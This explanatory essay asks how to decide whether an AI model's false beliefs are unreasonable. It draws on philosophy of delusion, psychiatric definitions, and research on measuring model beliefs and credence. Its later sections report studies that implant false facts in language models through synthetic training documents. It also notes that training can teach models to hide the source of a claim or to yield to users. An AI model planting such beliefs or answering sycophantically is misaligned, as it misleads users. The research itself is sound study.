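# Reference classes for judging whether an AI system's false beliefs are unreasonable

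## False belief and unreasonable belief

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state falsehoods confidently. Some of these errors look excusable because anyone with the same information would have made them, while others look like ones the system should have avoided. Telling them apart requires comparing the false belief with something else, such as what informed people think, what other models answer, or the evidence. The group of believers, systems or situations used for the comparison is the *reference class*. A *standard* is a rule that turns the comparison into a verdict, for example "most informed people would not believe this". An *unreasonable* belief is one that, by a stated standard, its holder should not have had.

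A belief here is a state that represents something as true and guides what its holder says and does. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, so it is easiest to begin with people, who do.

### Four properties of a belief

A belief can be false, confident, unreasonable or resistant to correction, and these properties are easy to confuse because the most striking errors have all four. A false belief does not match the world. Philosophers express degrees of confidence as a credence between 0 and 1, so a person whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.9 considers rain nine times as likely as a dry day. On the usual account, whether a belief is reasonable depends on the grounds the person had for it. Resistance to correction shows only later, when the person encounters counterevidence and either drops the belief or keeps it.

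The philosopher Ema Sullivan-Bissett (2025), in *Irrationality*, describes a rational belief as one that responds to sufficient evidence and stays sensitive to evidence against it. On this description, a rational belief can be false and an irrational belief can be true.

A misprint can produce a reasonable false belief. In an example from Sullivan-Bissett's *Monothematic delusions are misfunctioning beliefs* (2024), a reader checks an encyclopedia's credentials, looks for reasons to doubt it, finds none and believes what is printed there. But a typographical error has reversed the meaning the editors intended. The reader is wrong, but the fault lies in the source. Sullivan-Bissett compares such cases with a heart in a cold box on its way to a transplant, which pumps no blood although nothing is wrong with it. A heart with a congenital defect is different because the organ itself is faulty.

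A true belief can be unreasonable. Katie, another of Sullivan-Bissett's characters, believes that her wife is faithful. She relies on an occasional expression of love, even though her wife comes home late, takes telephone calls in the middle of the night and has lost interest in their intimate life. If we add to the story that all of this has an innocent explanation and there is no affair, Katie is right, but only by luck, and she should still have had doubts.

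Confidence and resistance to counterevidence do not in themselves make a belief unreasonable. High confidence is appropriate when the evidence is strong. A chemistry student whose experiment seems to refute the conservation of mass should suspect a faulty scale before doubting the law. Unreasonable beliefs can also be easy to correct. Someone who assumes without checking that the pharmacy opens on Sundays will give up the belief on finding the door locked. Psychiatrists nevertheless put great weight on resistance. In *Delusional Disorder*, an entry in a medical manual, Keshavan distinguishes a delusion from a mistaken belief by its persistence, unchanged, despite clear and reasonable evidence against it. He adds that the distinction is hard to draw when the belief is plausible, such as a belief that a spouse is unfaithful.

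### How a language model comes by its answers

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, building the answer one token at a time.

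Developers first set the parameters through *pretraining*. They run the model over an enormous number of web pages, books, articles and computer code, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. The training reduces the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it. This formula does not measure whether the text is true. If thousands of pages repeat a myth, a model that can reproduce the myth gets a lower sum than one that cannot. On many subjects, though, accurate statements outnumber myths, and a model that predicts text well also learns much correct information, more of it about capital cities than about the careers of minor officials.

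A model's training text ends at some date, called the model's *knowledge cutoff*. If a city elects a new mayor three months later, the model's parameters will not reflect the election, and a model relying on its parameters alone will probably name the old mayor.

Later training changes which answers the model favours. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict their preferences, and an algorithm then shifts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The feedback can instead come from a program that checks whether code runs or a sum is correct, or from another language model that grades answers against written guidelines. This training affects how often a model hedges or admits ignorance, and how it responds when a user objects. It can also do harm, because raters who prefer a confident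 answer to a correct but hesitant one will push the model towards confidence.

The *context* is the text and other material the model has as input during the current conversation. It includes the developer's instructions, the user's question, any documents the user has supplied and everything the model has already written. In many current systems, the model's writing includes a long passage of working before the final answer. The parameters normally stay fixed throughout a conversation, so any new information the model gets during it comes from the context. When the model uses a search tool, it writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and software places their text in the context.

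A model may therefore give the old mayor's name for different reasons. It may have had no search tool and no text from after the election, it may have searched and found only an outdated page, or it may have found the right page and contradicted it. The answer is false in each case, but we would judge a person differently for each of these mistakes. A model that repeats a myth found throughout its training text is similar to the reader misled by the misprint in the encyclopedia. However, the reader checked the encyclopedia's credentials, and pretraining has no comparable step beyond any filtering the developers did beforehand.

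### The comparison in ordinary judgements

When people call someone unreasonable, they are already comparing that person with others, usually without saying whom. The philosopher Sam Wilkinson (2020), in *Expressivism about Delusion Attribution*, discusses a mother who resists all the evidence that her son is guilty of the murder he was convicted of. She handles the evidence very badly, yet few people would call her delusional, because they expect mothers to believe this way and suspect they would do the same in her place. A juror who had no tie to the son and resisted the same evidence could expect much less sympathy. The mother and the juror have the same evidence and the same false belief, and differ only in the group an observer compares them to.

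Whether a belief counts as unreasonable can depend on what it is compared with. Sullivan-Bissett describes the psychologists' "Linda" task, in which 85 per cent of participants judged it more probable that a woman called Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. That cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A person who gives this answer is normal compared with the other participants, but has made an elementary error by the laws of probability. Philosophers disagree about which standard is fair. Some ask what a perfectly rational being with unlimited powers of computation would believe, while others think that a standard for humans has to allow for human limits.

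### The psychiatric definition of delusion

The American Psychiatric Association defines delusion in the glossary of its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5 (2013). *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) reproduces the definition in full. It begins with a false belief "based on incorrect inference about external reality". Critics have objected both to the requirement that the belief be false and to the requirement that it rest on incorrect inference. *Construct representation and definitions in psychopathology* raises the possibility that people who are sure the authorities are watching them, and who find proof of it in every trivial event, may turn out to be under surveillance. Few psychiatrists would want to withdraw the diagnosis for that reason. The DSM-5's chapter on psychotic disorders also describes delusions as "fixed beliefs" that do not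 change in the light of conflicting evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) points out that this second description omits the word "false".

"Incorrect inference" is doubtful for another reason. In the Capgras delusion, a person believes that an impostor has replaced a spouse or parent. Most people's bodies respond more strongly to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. In people with Capgras this difference is absent, so the face looks right but does not feel familiar. The psychologist Brendan Maher thought that such delusions come from normal reasoning about a very abnormal experience, which gives the person evidence that others lack. Bortolotti and Miyazono set out the standard reply, which is that the experience cannot be sufficient. Patients with damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex also lack the usual response to familiar faces, but they do not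 come to believe in impostors. Some theorists think biased reasoning is also needed. Others hold that, given the experience, adopting the belief is perfectly rational by the laws of probability, but keeping it against overwhelming counterevidence is unreasonable. If they are right, the same belief can be reasonable at first and become unreasonable as the evidence changes.

The definition also requires that the person hold the belief firmly "despite what almost everyone else believes". This requirement counts people without distinguishing those who know something about the matter from those who don't, and the Linda task illustrates the risk of doing so. The risk is small in ordinary clinical use, since almost everyone is competent to judge questions such as whether a patient is dead.

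The belief must also persist despite "incontrovertible and obvious proof or evidence to the contrary". This criterion compares the belief with the evidence, but it is hard to say what evidence would count. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that some delusions are unfalsifiable in practice. A woman who believes that a famous man secretly loves her can explain his silence by his need for discretion. Other delusions persist despite very clear evidence. Bortolotti and Miyazono mention a young woman who still believed she was dead after agreeing that dead people do not usually move or talk, and that she did both. In the clinic, the evidence nearly always agrees with what most people believe, and the definition requires a delusion to conflict with both, so a clinician rarely has to ask which matters more.

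Under the manual's definition, a belief is a delusion only if it is "not ordinarily accepted by other members of the person's culture or subculture", and its example of an exempt belief is an article of religious faith. The comparison therefore narrows from almost everyone to the person's own community. Wilkinson repeats a case, originally from fieldwork in Sudan, of people who believe that ebony trees overhear conversations and know the plans of witches, and who read the trees' knowledge from the ashes of a burnt twig. A psychiatrist would worry about someone who came to this view alone in a European city, but someone who grew up among people who hold it has learned it the way everyone learns most things.

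There are also practical reasons for the clause. *Why is belief in God not a delusion*, a 2017 paper by Robert Ross and Ryan McKay, argues that dropping it would pathologise billions of religious believers. Their 2020 article in The Conversation, *Is belief in God a delusion*, describes a young Bengali woman in Australia who believed that a jinn, an invisible spirit, had possessed her husband. Her psychiatrists needed a Muslim Bengali caseworker to advise them on how her culture bore on what they were seeing. Without such advice, clinicians rely on the norms of their own surroundings, which may be a poor guide to who is ill.

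One objection to exempting shared beliefs from the definition of delusion is that it excuses the errors of a whole group. McKay and Ross defend the exemption but also give the case against it. An Australian man believed that someone had stolen his penis and replaced it with another man's, which was plainly a delusion. In some other countries, some people share beliefs in genital theft, which occasionally spread as epidemics, so the same belief would seem not to count as a delusion there. The founder of a religion would count as deluded until the religion had enough followers. The psychologist Max Coltheart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asks, "Couldn't a belief held by all members of one's community still be delusional?"

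This dispute becomes much less heated once we distinguish whether a belief is unreasonable from whether the person holding it is ill, since a belief can be very unreasonable without the person being ill. The clause helps a clinician decide who needs treatment, and for that it matters a good deal whether a person came up with a belief alone or learned it from neighbours. It doesn't show that the neighbours are right or that they have good grounds. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* explains that psychiatrists have a separate term, the overvalued idea, for a rigid and preoccupying belief that others in the culture or subculture share. In *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions*, Anna Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett (2024) also separate unreasonable belief from illness. Conspiracy theorists can be as resistant to counterevidence as people with clinical delusions, yet most psychologists now treat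 conspiracy beliefs as a normal phenomenon. Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett conclude that delusions about a single theme should not count as pathologies of belief either.

Separating false beliefs from unreasonable ones doesn't settle which community to use as the standard. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, told the psychiatrists who first assessed him that he was the ideological leader of an order of Knights Templar and would soon be regent of the country. According to *Delusions and Responsibility for Action*, delusions alone would have meant under Norwegian law that he was not responsible for his crimes. The court eventually held him responsible. His political ideas were wildly deviant by the standards of Norwegians in general, but many of them were common among militant far-right extremists. This is an example of what statisticians and philosophers call the reference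 class problem, in which a case belongs to many groups and the answer depends on which group is used.

### Disapproval and its grounds

In *Against Defining Delusion* (2021), Wilkinson draws a more radical lesson from the failure to find a watertight definition. He argues that calling someone delusional expresses disapproval of a way of believing and does not describe the person as "six feet tall" does. His everyday example is a football supporter who tells a friend, "You're delusional if you think that Manchester United can qualify for the Champions League!" He contrasts this with a basketball coach who considers nobody under six feet two and calls a player too short, which only reports that the player falls below the benchmark. Two people may agree on every fact about a belief and still disagree over whether it is delusional, just as they may over whether an act is wrong. If this is correct,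 people who use the word are not applying a list of conditions, so no such list will define it.

Bortolotti and Zambra (2025), in *Criterios epistémicos para la atribución de creencias delirantes*, accept that calling a belief delusional expresses disapproval, but think the grounds for doing so can be spelled out. They reject falsity, bizarre content, lack of evidence and failure to respond to objections as criteria. A jealous husband's delusion may be true, and its content is not bizarre. People with delusions usually have some evidence, if only a strange experience, and they respond to objections. A man who takes his own reflection for a stranger will, when told that it looks like him, answer that the stranger's eyes are smaller. Bortolotti and Zambra keep two criteria. The belief is *implausible*, meaning that it clashes with what the person judging it already believes, and often with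 the holder's other beliefs. It is also *unshakeable*, meaning that the holder will discuss the evidence and answer every argument but does not give the belief up. They compare this to a child who learns the rules of a memory game, waits for each turn and then refuses to lose.

Bortolotti and Zambra acknowledge that implausibility, so defined, depends on who is judging. Prejudices about women or minorities can be as resistant to evidence as any textbook delusion, but people are so used to hearing them that they don't call them delusions. People can also wrongly dismiss a claim as implausible. The journalist Gary Webb reported in the 1990s that American government agencies were complicit in cocaine smuggling. Critics dismissed this as a baseless conspiracy theory and his reputation collapsed, but about ten years later his account proved at least partly true. Unshakeability is more promising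 than implausibility as something to measure, since an experimenter can present counterevidence and record what happens, though somebody still has to decide whether the counterevidence was good enough to justify a change of mind.

AI researchers have begun to borrow the word "delusion" for errors that a model makes with high confidence, and Wilkinson's warning applies to them too. Calling a model's error delusional or unreasonable may express only the speaker's reaction unless the speaker names a benchmark. Naming one makes the remark more like the coach's and lets other people check it.

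### Three families of standard

Proposals for judging the false beliefs of AI systems use three kinds of benchmark. Under an informed-human standard, a model's belief is unreasonable if most people with the relevant knowledge would not hold it. Under a model-based standard, the model's answer is compared with the answers that other systems, or the same system on other occasions, would give to the same question. Under an evidential standard, a belief is unreasonable if the information the model had, from its training and its context, did not support it.

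## How to tell what a model believes and how firmly

Evaluators have to show that a model holds a false belief before they can compare that belief with anything else. A false sentence is weak evidence of this, because the model may not take the sentence to be true. If a user asks for a speech by someone who thinks the earth is flat, the model will write falsehoods without making any mistake. If a user insists on a yes or a no to whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, the model has to guess. Presenting the guess as knowledge can mislead the user, but the fault is then in the presentation rather than in a belief.

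### Assertion and role-play

In conversation, people assume that speakers believe what they assert. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation of this puzzle, known as *Moore's paradox*, is that asserting something implies that you believe it, so the second half of the sentence contradicts what the first half implied. It isn't odd to read "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet and then add that you don't believe it.

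Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models recognise this. They had a speaker called Robin make 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", each with three different endings: Moore's "but I don't believe that", the harmless "but that's okay" and the contradictory "but it isn't". Twelve models judged whether what Robin said made sense. Overall, they accepted Moore's sentences less often than the harmless ones and more often than the contradictions, which is also how people rank them. When the story instead had Robin reading the statement from a worksheet, acceptance of Moore's sentences rose by an average of 53 percentage points in models that reasoned before answering and 40 points in those that did not. Acceptance of the harmless sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points, so the worksheet did not simply make everything sound acceptable.

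The models seem to have learned this as a rule about sentences. Zheng and colleagues also asked them what Robin would say in each of twelve situations and, separately, which of those situations she might be in when she says Moore's sentence. The two sets of answers often didn't match. In one situation, Robin has seen the engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but still believes that it isn't. Many of the models judged that she would never say "it is safe, but I don't believe it", yet when given the sentence, they accepted that she might be the speaker. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning. These results concern how models judge another speaker, so they don't show whether the models' own assertions express beliefs.

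Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, treat everything a model says as role-play, and they credit the character with a belief if the model answers consistently as though the belief were true. In one of their tests, a model that agrees that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird should also agree that blackbirds have wings. They found that a model's truthfulness was steady in some conversations but mirrored its earlier answers in others. A falsehood that appears only after a run of other falsehoods is therefore poor evidence of belief, and a tester should ask the question again in a fresh conversation. Consistent answers are not conclusive either, because a model might play the same part every time.

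### Whether a model has anything to criticise

Sceptics think that a language model has no states that could be unreasonable. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has argued that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences of text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and we came to track the truth, at least about some things, as a by-product. Similarly, a model might predict text better by keeping track of which sentences are true. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the sceptics' inference the "redescription fallacy". They add that sceptics overlook the training after pretraining, which optimises models for things other than prediction.

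*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) sets out a stronger sceptical argument before answering it. According to this argument, a model's internal states may represent the world, but not every representation is a belief. If I imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, nothing is wrong with my imagining just because it is false, whereas if I believed it, the falsehood alone would make my belief defective. Beliefs are held to a standard of truth, but a pretrained model's internal states are judged by how much they help to predict the training text. A simple but false picture of the world would meet that standard better than a true one if it led to better predictions. On this view, the model has representations but no beliefs, so it makes no sense to call it irrational.

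Hofweber and colleagues accept this argument for models that have had only ordinary pretraining, but they think it fails for many others. When developers reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states gain the further function of producing such answers, and a state that leads to a false answer performs that function badly. Giving a model camera images of its surroundings could have the same effect. So could pretraining on text that the developers selected for its truth, though text that merely happens to be true would not be enough. On their view, models tuned for truthfulness are subject to some of the same norms as people. They should not hold contradictory beliefs, and their credences should obey the laws of probability.

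Their argument about credences relies on a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. One way to measure the error is to subtract each credence from 1 if the statement is true and from 0 if it is false, square the results and add them. Whether or not it rains, this person's total is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a total of 0.50. Joyce showed that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that have a lower error whatever turns out to be true, so a believer who aims at the truth has a reason to obey those laws.

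A sceptic can still object that this training doesn't aim at truth. Human raters reward what they *think* is true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, so the new function of the internal states may be to satisfy raters. I find this objection less convincing when a program checks whether a sum is correct. The problem also applies to humans, since perception gives us only how things appear.

Contradictory answers are also hard to interpret. A model that contradicts itself may be failing to be consistent, or it may be correctly reproducing its training text, since text on the internet is full of contradictions. Hofweber and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two by training models from scratch on text whose consistency the researchers control.

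Hofweber and colleagues do not apply norms about *changing* beliefs to the models of the time, because they find it unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. Withholding these norms would excuse a model that finds the right page and then contradicts it, which is hard to accept. But they also say that people get evidence by learning from others as well as by looking, and a model with search results in its context seems to be in a similar position.

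### Four conditions for a belief-like state

A model may be capable of having beliefs without having one about the matter in question. Economists can find out what a person believes by offering bets, but this doesn't work for a model because it can't collect winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend examining the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence. A common tool is a *probe*, a small separate program that researchers train to sort activations for true sentences from those for false ones. The probe receives only the activations, not the sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. They propose four conditions that a state must meet to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

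*Accuracy* means that the state matches the facts on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Suppose a probe finds a state that is high for sentences about Europe and low for sentences about Asia. If half of the sentences about each continent are true, this state matches the truth only half the time. It may be useful to the model, but it can't be what the model takes to be true, and it doesn't explain why the model is good at geography.

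Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test. It is difficult to say which falsehoods a system ought to believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. They note that the philosopher David Lewis, by contrast, thought we should interpret a person as making the errors that we would have made, or should have made, with the same evidence and training. On his approach, we compare a person with other believers even before we ask whether a belief is reasonable. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this by starting with easy questions, where we can expect true beliefs, and extending the method to false beliefs once it works.

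*Coherence* requires the state to be roughly consistent, to stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and to cover combinations of sentences. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that were highly accurate on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the training method and the part of the model. A state that marks both a sentence and its negation as true fails the coherence condition, even if it is accurate on sentences without negations.

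*Uniformity* means that the same state, read in the same way, tracks truth across subjects. A state that tracks truth for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities fails this condition. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence of this problem in real models, where the pattern separating true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the condition is partly for researchers' convenience. A model could track truth in a piecemeal way that no simple probe can read, and better tools might then reveal a pattern that today's tools miss.

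*Use* requires that the model rely on the state in producing its answers. To test this, researchers alter the state and see whether the answers change. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a shopper who wants to save money and asks whether to buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. If researchers shift the state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false" and the model now recommends the $75 one "because it is cheaper", the model was relying on that state. If the recommendation never changes, the state fails the condition, even though it may contain accurate information. Such tests are harder for beliefs than for grammar, because how a model uses a belief depends on what else it is doing. For example, a deceptive model also needs true beliefs, but its answers will look very different from an honest model's.

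In any set of sentences that researchers can use for testing, truth correlates with many other properties. The sentences have to be uncontroversial, so most of the true ones are also easy to verify online and accepted by most Westerners. A probe trained on them may have found a state that represents *what most people believe*. This would make no difference for the capital of France, but for a popular myth, the probe might indicate that the model believes the myth when it only represents the myth as popular. Testing whether the state is uniform across subjects and whether the model uses it helps to distinguish the two. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model has a state that meets all four conditions.

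### One credence behind many answers

A belief should affect more than one kind of answer. Someone who thinks rain is likely will say so when asked, take an umbrella and refuse to bet on a dry day. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether models' answers were consistent in this way.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. Some were patients who might need a test for chronic kidney disease, some came from transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf, and the rest were social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. For each case, a model was separately asked 16 questions, three about how probable something was and thirteen that required a decision. Many of the decisions were equivalent. For instance, the model might have to act if the probability was above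 20 per cent, or decide whether to take a bet that gained four points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. These are equivalent because someone who only wants to maximise expected points should take the bet whenever the probability is above 20 per cent.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as a credence, lay behind all 16 answers. For the decisions, they used the formula

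log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b · log(z / (1 − z)), with b > 0,

where P is the probability that the model takes the action. The numbers a and b are fixed for each question, and *z* varies from case to case. A higher credence therefore always makes the action more likely. After fitting the formula on some cases, they turned to new ones, estimated *z* from a model's answers to some of the questions and used it to predict the other answers.

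This worked well for the most capable models. Given two cases with different answers, the predictions put them in the right order between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. The best models also remained predictable when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two domains and applied it to the third. Weaker models were less predictable, and their actions depended on the wording. They often needed a higher credence before taking an action if the instructions described it as a bet.

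In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. These results give some reason for more optimism about capable models, at least for yes-or-no questions with the relevant information in the prompt. Some philosophers, who think a system has a belief whenever attributing that belief predicts its actions well enough, could accept the results as direct evidence of belief. Smolin and Wilder say a sceptic could accept every prediction and still deny that the models believe anything. The results are useful for judging errors even if this dispute is unsettled, because a false answer that is part of a pattern including the model's decisions is much less likely to be a slip or a blind guess.

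### Beliefs that researchers implant

Researchers can also study belief by trying to create it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). Their most successful method was *synthetic document finetuning*. A language model wrote tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the false fact as true. The researchers then trained Llama further on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method with putting a persuasive statement of the fact in the prompt, and with a technique that edits specific parameters to replace one fact with another.

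The first tests checked whether the model used the fact without being asked about it. For example, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Models with the fact in their prompt and models trained on the documents both tended to apply it, unless the fact was absurd. Editing the parameters worked poorly. From these tests alone, the researchers might have concluded that a model believes whatever its prompt tells it.

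The difference appeared when researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it really believed. In another, a second model argued against the false claim over four turns. Models that had the claim only in their prompt often gave it up, as if they had been playing a role. Document-trained models mostly held on to it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference. For example, one noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

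Some results are hard to classify as either belief or role-play. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as false. Because the false law guides some of the model's answers but not others, it would be misleading to say simply that the model believes the law or that it doesn't. Anyone who calls the belief unreasonable should say in which tasks it appeared.

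Slocum and colleagues also used an ordinary truth probe, which classified most of the implanted facts as true, including those that were only in the prompt. Since the prompted models often abandoned these facts under pressure, a positive reading does not establish a firm belief. The researchers then trained stricter probes to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Even when a probe can tell an implanted fact from a true one, the model need not disbelieve the implanted fact, because the probe may have picked up on the wording of the synthetic documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do.

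Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked more closely at the difference between training and prompting. They put a false fact in a labelled part of the prompt, for instance that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, then asked for the elevation of Canada's capital. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. Without additional training, Qwen3-8B sometimes went along with such facts but almost always said they came from the prompt.

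They then tried to make a single model that would believe any fact placed in the labelled part of the prompt. They trained it on documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact in that part of the prompt before the document. On simple questions about facts not in the training, the rate of belief rose from 0.09 in the untrained model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. On some harder questions, the model came close to models trained separately on each fact. But it abandoned the false fact more often than they did when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed.

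Counting any mention of the prompt as a failure is too strict. Someone who says "according to the timetable, the train leaves at nine" usually believes that it does. The rule matters most for events after the knowledge cutoff, where the prompt is the model's only source and the model is right to name it. In another experiment, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, and the measured rate of belief went up. They warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning its source.

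To get around this problem, the researchers used a technique that translates activations from the middle of the model into words. When the untrained model processed a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the translations. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely as they did for true facts. The researchers had not trained the model to make these words rarer, so their rarity is better evidence of belief than the model's silence. By these tests, training can give a model false beliefs that it acts on and defends, whether or not we should blame it for believing fabricated documents.

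### Three measures of confidence

How firmly a model believes something depends partly on its credence and partly on how well the belief survives challenge. Researchers can estimate credence from token probabilities, from the model's stated confidence, or from how consistently it answers the same question when asked repeatedly. Pushing back on an answer is an imperfect test of whether the belief survives challenge, since a model may give way only because its training rewarded agreement with users.

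Token probabilities are not credences as they stand, since they measure how likely some words are to come next and not how likely a claim is to be true. Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to convert them. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, such as "yes" and "indeed", and call the total A. Call the total for replies that dissent D. The model's credence in p is then

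credence in p = A / (A + D).

Suppose assenting replies have a total probability of 0.54, dissenting replies have 0.06, and the remaining 0.40 goes to evasions such as "As an AI language model, I can't comment on that". The model's credence is then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.9. Using the probability of assent alone would greatly understate its confidence. Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that p" so that they can check whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence. They also restrict their account to what a model *reveals* in its answers. The formula does not work for a model that lies, because it would give a high credence for a claim that the model doesn't believe.

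This method has a problem when a model reasons before answering. As Zheng and colleagues point out, the probability of the final answer then reflects the particular reasoning that came before it. Suppose a model reasons about the same question five times. It concludes "yes" three times and "no" twice, each time giving its answer a probability of 0.99. Each run on its own looks almost certain, but the average probability of "yes" over the five runs is about 0.6.

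Stated confidence is easier to obtain, because the researcher only has to ask the model for a probability. Smolin and Wilder tested how well this number predicts the rest of a model's behaviour. For the best models, it captured over 90 per cent of the predictive power they got from all the other answers combined, and for weak models much less. Training and instructions can also change the stated number, so a model can learn to sound modest or certain without behaving any differently.

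Measuring agreement means asking a model the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer. The result depends on a setting called *temperature*, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the answers will nearly all agree even if the model's credence is barely above a half. At a temperature of one, if the model answers without reasoning first, the share of "yes" answers is an estimate of the token probability of "yes". Agreement provides more information than that probability when the model reasons before answering, because it can reason differently in each run.

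Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's stated probability depends on the reasoning it writes first. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about a case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Researchers who keep the reasoning fixed and repeat only the request for a probability will therefore find more agreement than if they had the model reason afresh each time.

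### When the measures disagree

When these measures disagree, they are often measuring different things. If every run ends with near certainty but the runs contradict one another, the high token probability describes each individual run, while the spread of answers across runs describes the model. A user who saw only one run got a far more confident answer than the model's answers as a whole justify. We can criticise that run for overconfidence without attributing a firm false belief to the model.

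Suppose a model says it is 95 per cent sure when a minor official was born, but names four different years in ten attempts. The repeated answers are better evidence of what it believes than the stated confidence, and the model has no settled belief about the year. Its fault is presenting a guess as knowledge, so it shouldn't be judged by a standard for unreasonable beliefs.

The opposite pattern, in which a model gives the same answer every time but states low confidence, is harder to interpret. The model could be guessing consistently, like someone who says "a hundred" whenever asked how many sweets are in a jar. Or it could believe the answer firmly but have learned to hedge in training. The model's decisions can help distinguish the two. If it acts on the claim even when the instructions set a large penalty for mistakes, its hedging is probably a habit of speech. If it acts only when the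 penalty is small, its stated low confidence is probably about right.

A model's decisions don't always settle how confident it is either. In Smolin and Wilder's weaker models, a single hidden number still accounted for some of the variation in the answers, but the probabilities the models stated did not match the thresholds at which they acted. We might be able to say that such a model is more confident of one claim than of another, but not that its credence in either is 0.9. It would then be unclear how to judge that model by a standard that counts false beliefs as unreasonable only when they are held with a credence above 0.9, and an evaluator should report the range that the different measures give.

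## What a reference class should hold fixed

A hospital judging a doctor who gave a wrong dose from memory has to decide whom to compare her with. She might have done as well as other doctors working from memory, but worse than doctors who had a reference book open. Both comparisons are accurate and differ only in what they hold fixed. The same choice arises for a language model. Philosophers have studied this choice in the theories of probability and knowledge.

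### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn described the reference class problem for probability in 1866. Roth and Tolbert explain it with life insurance in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (2025). A company can't observe the probability that a customer called Alice will die within a year. It can only count how many people like her died within a year in the past. People can be like her in age, weight or medical history, and each grouping may give a different death rate. If the company insists on people who match her in every way, it will find none.

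Roth and Tolbert also repeat a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 10 of whom paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he got in without paying is 0.99 if we go by all spectators, 0.1 if by scouts and about 0.33 if by Canadians. (Strictly, these figures imply that Alfred paid, because nine scouts and two Canadians can only fit among ten payers if one payer was both. With 11 payers, the puzzle would work.) Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This doesn't help with Alfred, because neither the class of scouts nor the class of Canadians contains the other, and the class of Canadian scouts contains only him.

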